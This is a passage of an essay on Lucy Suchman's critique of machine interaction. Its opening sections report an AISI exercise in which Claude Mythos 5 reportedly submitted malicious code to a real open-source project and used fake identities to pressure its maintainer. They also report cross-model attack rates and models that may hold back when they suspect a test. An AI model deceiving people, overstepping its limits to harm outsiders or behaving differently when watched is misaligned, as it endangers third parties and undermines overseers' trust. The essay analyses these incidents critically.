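The flooded road is an easy case in one respect, since nobody suspects the CAD program of having tendencies of its own. A harder case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

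AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

AISI accepts that the way it set up the exercise explains much of what the models did. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the exercise could not be solved within its rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it was too slow to reconsider. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where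 it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

AISI then investigated alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

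| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The arrangement was much the same each time but the results ranged from none to 60%, so part of the difference must come from the model. Among OpenAI's models the newest attacked most, so the table does not show that newer models are safer in general. Even the improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often and may have held back for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos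 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. GPT-6 Astra's figure is doubtful because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero may be partly due to the set-up, since its reasoning shows that it stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, and it might have gone further if there had been fewer of them.

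Järviniemi and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the model and changing its information. They resumed Mythos 5's original task, in simulation, from just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25. Yet when they gave Mythos 5 the heavily edited summary and asked it directly, outside the task, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

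Suchman's best reply would begin from these results. Mythos 5 responded differently when someone asked it a question, set it a long task or wrote down a prohibition, so even its own contribution is a pattern that appears only in particular arrangements, not a fixed quantity of aggression inside it. The comparison of eight models is itself a cut, because the researchers kept everything else as constant as they could so that "the model" would stand out as the thing that varied. This showed developers where to look. People also made the model that the comparison isolated, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favors completing tasks caused the behavior, though they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

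In August AISI had drawn the boundary around its own network settings, instructions and monitoring. Both cuts are accurate, but either alone would mislead. AISI would have shifted its share of the responsibility to Anthropic if it had published only the study of the models, and Anthropic would have shifted its own share to AISI if it had mentioned only the missing safeguards. Each organisation described both the permissive set-up and the model's conduct, which is roughly what accountability in Barad's sense would require.

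The reply does raise a problem for Suchman, who opens her essay with Barad's statement that agency is "not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". If that means the parts of an arrangement bring no tendencies with them, the table is evidence against it. A company that installs a model on its own network needs to know what tendencies the model is likely to bring. Suchman can admit that parts bring tendencies more easily than a strict believer in symmetry could, because she already holds that the parts differ.

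Her approach also draws attention to the maintainer, whom Mythos 5 often described as a simulated part of the exercise. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument on the question, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Chasin had worried that picturing machines as servants blurs the difference between machines and the people who serve. Mythos 5 classed the maintainer with the machines, though maintainers do the unglamorous work of checking shared software, and this one kept the malicious code out.

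## Whether machines can interact as people do

Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real maintainer for part of a simulation. People also misjudge one another, but they often discover this in conversation, because each can tell from the other's reply how their own last remark was understood. Suchman's oldest argument is that machines and their users cannot reach an understanding this way. She first made it about the copier and still defended it in 2021.

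### The argument and its ambiguity

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Instructions presuppose abilities that they do not specify.
2. People supply those abilities by making sense of a situation together and repairing misunderstandings as they arise.
3. A machine registers only a narrow trace of what its users are doing and of the situation they are in.
4. Therefore, machines do not interact with people as people interact with each other.

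In 1985, Suchman supported the first premise by comparing a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler can look at it. But the traveler has to work out how the map relates to the ground, and cannot do so by studying the map alone.

The second premise comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. In one of Suchman's examples, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that their feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor realizes that the patient has misunderstood the word, explains that it means a very fast heartbeat, and gets a proper answer. The patient could not have found the mistake, because they had answered the question as they understood it. If the doctor had let it pass, the conversation would have seemed normal.

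Listeners also affect what a speaker says while the speaker is still talking. A lecturer who sees frowns may put a point more simply. In another transcript, John says that he took a course, then stops for half a second. Ann takes the silence as the end of his turn and asks "In how to quit?", while John is already recommending the course. Suchman argues that no analyst could settle whether the silence was a pause or a gap between speakers, because John and Ann treated it differently.

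The third premise was plainly true of the copier, which had a few sensors and no microphone, so the conclusion follows for the copier and for any device that senses as little. But Suchman's stronger claim, about the abilities that plans leave unspecified, applies to computation in general. Better sensors would answer the argument about the copier but not this claim, which implies that a program still could not work out what the extra information meant.

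Both claims are open to evidence. In her 1986 talk, Suchman declined to argue *a priori* that intelligence and conversation are unique to persons. She wanted to examine how engineers had come to apply those words to machines.

### ELIZA and hidden misunderstanding

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote a family of programs called ELIZA, which exchanged typed messages with people in ordinary English. Some people reportedly typed to ELIZA for a while believing they were writing to a colleague.

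Suchman draws on an experiment by Garfinkel in which students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone in another room who they believed was a counselor. This person answered at random, but the students took the answers as advice. One asked whether to come to school every evening to study, was told no, and reported that the counselor had advised against it. When two answers contradicted each other, students assumed that the counselor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.

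An exchange can therefore go smoothly even when the machine understands little. Weizenbaum recognized that ELIZA had worked largely by concealing its lack of understanding, and wrote that a useful partner would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the person could correct them. This is a more demanding standard than Turing's, which was whether a questioner could tell the machine's answers from a person's. A machine could pass Turing's test despite misunderstandings that nobody noticed, but such misunderstandings could seriously harm a patient in a conversation about medication.

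The linguist Emily Bender (2024) argues that the coherence of a language model's text is likewise "in the eye of the beholder". Bender writes that models learn from the form of language without access to its meaning and have no communicative intent. Readers do much of the interpreting, but Garfinkel's students did the same with answers from a human being, so the readers' contribution alone cannot distinguish a machine from a person. The students lacked a counselor who would tell them when they had misunderstood, and researchers can test whether a model does that. Bender's premise about form is also harder to apply to models that train on images and sound as well as text.

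### Vera and Simon's objection

In a 1993 debate in the journal *Cognitive Science*, Vera and Simon argued that symbolic computation could account for situated action. They defined a symbol as any pattern that a system can store, compare with others and use to refer to something, whether or not the system is conscious of it. On this view, a driver who rounds a bend without thinking about the steering wheel is applying the stored rule "if the road curves to the left, turn left". Perception reduces a complicated scene to the condition "curves to the left", and the motor system expands the command into arm movements. If the road forks, further rules direct the driver's attention to the relevant branch.

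Vera and Simon attacked an example from Suchman's 1987 book, in which someone plans a canoe route through rapids. Once in the water, she wrote, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on your skills. They replied that anyone likely to need to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. An expert's plan, they argued, is a strategy that makes each action depend on current conditions and includes ways to recover after drifting off course.

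Their description of the descent is still close to Suchman's. In it, the canoeist puts avoiding the next obstacle ahead of following the planned route, then returns to the route. They also acknowledge in a footnote that she accepted that the plan determines how the canoeist starts. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether paddling skill consists of stored rules.

Suchman replied in the same issue and drew on that exchange for the first chapter of the 2007 edition. Her comparison with maps suggests an answer to the point about strategies. A strategy may specify what to do if the canoe drifts left, but someone still has to recognize, in this particular water, that it is drifting and that the drift matters. Vera and Simon would add rules for recognizing this, as they did for the fork in the road, but Suchman would ask how anyone recognizes when those rules apply.

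William Clancey (1993) also replied to them, but with a different argument. He wrote that researchers on situated cognition reject the idea that structures and processes in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people create. That claim is about brains and leaves open whether a computer could acquire the same skills without relying on such symbols.

This possibility matters for language models because engineers specify the arithmetic and the training procedure but do not write rules for holding a conversation. Garfinkel's argument that instructions always need further interpretation counts against a machine that must be told how to apply each instruction, but it does not rule out a machine with an ability that nobody wrote down. People must have such an ability, or they could never begin to follow an instruction. The argument therefore fails as a proof about computation in general,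 though it remains a good argument against the copier's help system.

Vera and Simon's argument is weaker on interaction. They wrote that for many purposes of simulation it is of "no special significance that thought is social", as long as the program has the relevant knowledge in memory. But the doctor already knew what palpitations were and still needed the patient's odd answer to discover that something had gone wrong.

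### What current models can hear and see

In the 2021 afterword to her talk, Suchman judged that there had been "notably little progress" towards systems capable of social interaction. She based this on chapters from 2007 and wrote it before ChatGPT appeared. She attributed advances in AI to larger networks, more data and storage, and faster processing. Duguid had also doubted that more computing power was a remedy, remarking that enthusiasts had turned Moore's observation about how processing power grows into a promise of endless improvement.

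The enthusiasts were more right than either expected. With enough data and computing power, developers trained models that can hold long conversations on almost any subject. "Notably little progress" is out of date as a general verdict on conversational machines.

The third premise has weakened most. Some current models take in speech and images. Suchman said in 1986 that the users' talk was her richest source of information about what they were trying to do with the copier, and that seeing their actions was just as crucial. A model with a microphone and a camera above the copier would receive the question "So it made four of the first?" and might well infer that there were more pages to copy.

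A model may still make poor use of what it receives. The copier's users often resolved a difficulty by looking at a part and pointing to it, so a model that misread the camera's image could miss what they meant. Inconsistency would also be a problem, because if a model follows an instruction once and then misreads it in slightly different words, the user cannot tell what has been established between them.

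Most chat assistants also have less access to their users than the technology allows. In typed chat, the model receives a finished message. A lecturer who sees a listener frown might put the next point more simply, but the model cannot see the user frown partway through its answer. This limit comes from how companies and users set up the exchange, and a different interface could reduce it.

People also still do much of the work of making a machine part of a conversation. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026), in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, uses video recordings to examine how people bring ChatGPT into an exchange. The people in the recordings establish the timing that defines its role, and they treat it as a dynamic, humanlike participant only at some moments. This fits Suchman's account of interaction better than the idea that a machine either is or is not a conversational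 partner. The study does not show how well ChatGPT performs its part in the exchange.

### Asking before answering

The second premise is about people, and nothing in AI has weakened it. Researchers need to test whether models now do their share of the work that people do when they interact. Models can ask what a user means and revise an answer after a correction. It is harder to notice, without being told, that a question is needed.

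In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues examined logs of conversations between people and between people and AI assistants. Grounding is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. The assistants were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns. These breakdowns resembled Suchman's garden paths in that the trouble began before anyone noticed it.

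*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues, shows how such trouble can develop. The team split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the full instructions at once. They tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, produce a full solution too early, and then rely on it even as new information arrived. They generally did not recover after making a mistake.

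Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may well be too pessimistic for the models of late 2026. Laban and colleagues also simulated the user with a program. A real user who saw the wrong solution would probably object, so the experiment left out the user's part in repairing misunderstandings.

Still, the failure is important because it occurred in models that could complete the tasks. They had all the necessary words by the end but were bad at keeping an early interpretation open to correction, so better sensors would not have helped. The most likely remedy is different training, for instance rewarding a model for a well-timed question as well as for a complete answer. If that works, it will count against Suchman's general claim about computation, but her claim will look stronger if models keep guessing after serious attempts to train them out of it.

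### Doing the job without the conversation

Meanwhile, AI agents have become much better at finishing work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

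This bears on the first premise. Clients' instructions are still incomplete, so an agent that produces acceptable work from them has filled in at least some of what they left out. The claim that only people can do this is no longer plausible. The agent still fails on most of the projects, though a failure may be due to poor workmanship rather than misunderstanding.

The score is weaker evidence about mutual intelligibility, because it measures only the finished product. A good product suggests that the agent grasped what the client wanted, but it does not show that the client understood what the agent was doing, or that either could have discovered and corrected a misunderstanding. Similarly, the copier sometimes displayed the right instruction at the right moment, but this did not make its users any better able to explain a problem to it.

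Many clients want a finished logo and would rather not discuss it, so they would be happy with an agent that gets the job right from a written brief. Suchman herself concluded in 1986 that designers were less engaged in simulating human communication than in "engineering alternatives to talk's situated properties", and such an agent is one of those alternatives.

An agent that does not notice an ambiguity in its brief can work alone for hours and build a great deal on one wrong assumption before anyone looks. In this case, Mythos 5's greater autonomy left fewer chances for repair, and AISI had no real-time monitoring that might have caught its mistake about the maintainer.

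### Suchman on present-day AI

Suchman's current research extends her critique of AI to the military, according to Lancaster University's *Professor Lucy Suchman*. Her most direct recent statement on how people talk about AI is a 2023 commentary, *The Uncontroversial "Thingness" of AI*, in which she asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, whatever their opinion of it. She suggests that critics who argue about the powers or dangers of "AI" help to sustain this view, which in turn attracts investment. She doesn't deny that the techniques exist, but she wants people to examine particular ones, where they are used and what effects they have.

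Suchman's objection to asking whether "AI" can interact as people do has some force. A model has very different access to its user's situation when it speaks with someone over video, chats by text or works alone overnight, so there may be no single answer that covers all three. But the objection does not apply to narrower questions, such as whether a particular assistant helping a patient over the phone would notice that the patient had misunderstood the word "palpitations". Researchers could answer that question by recording the calls.
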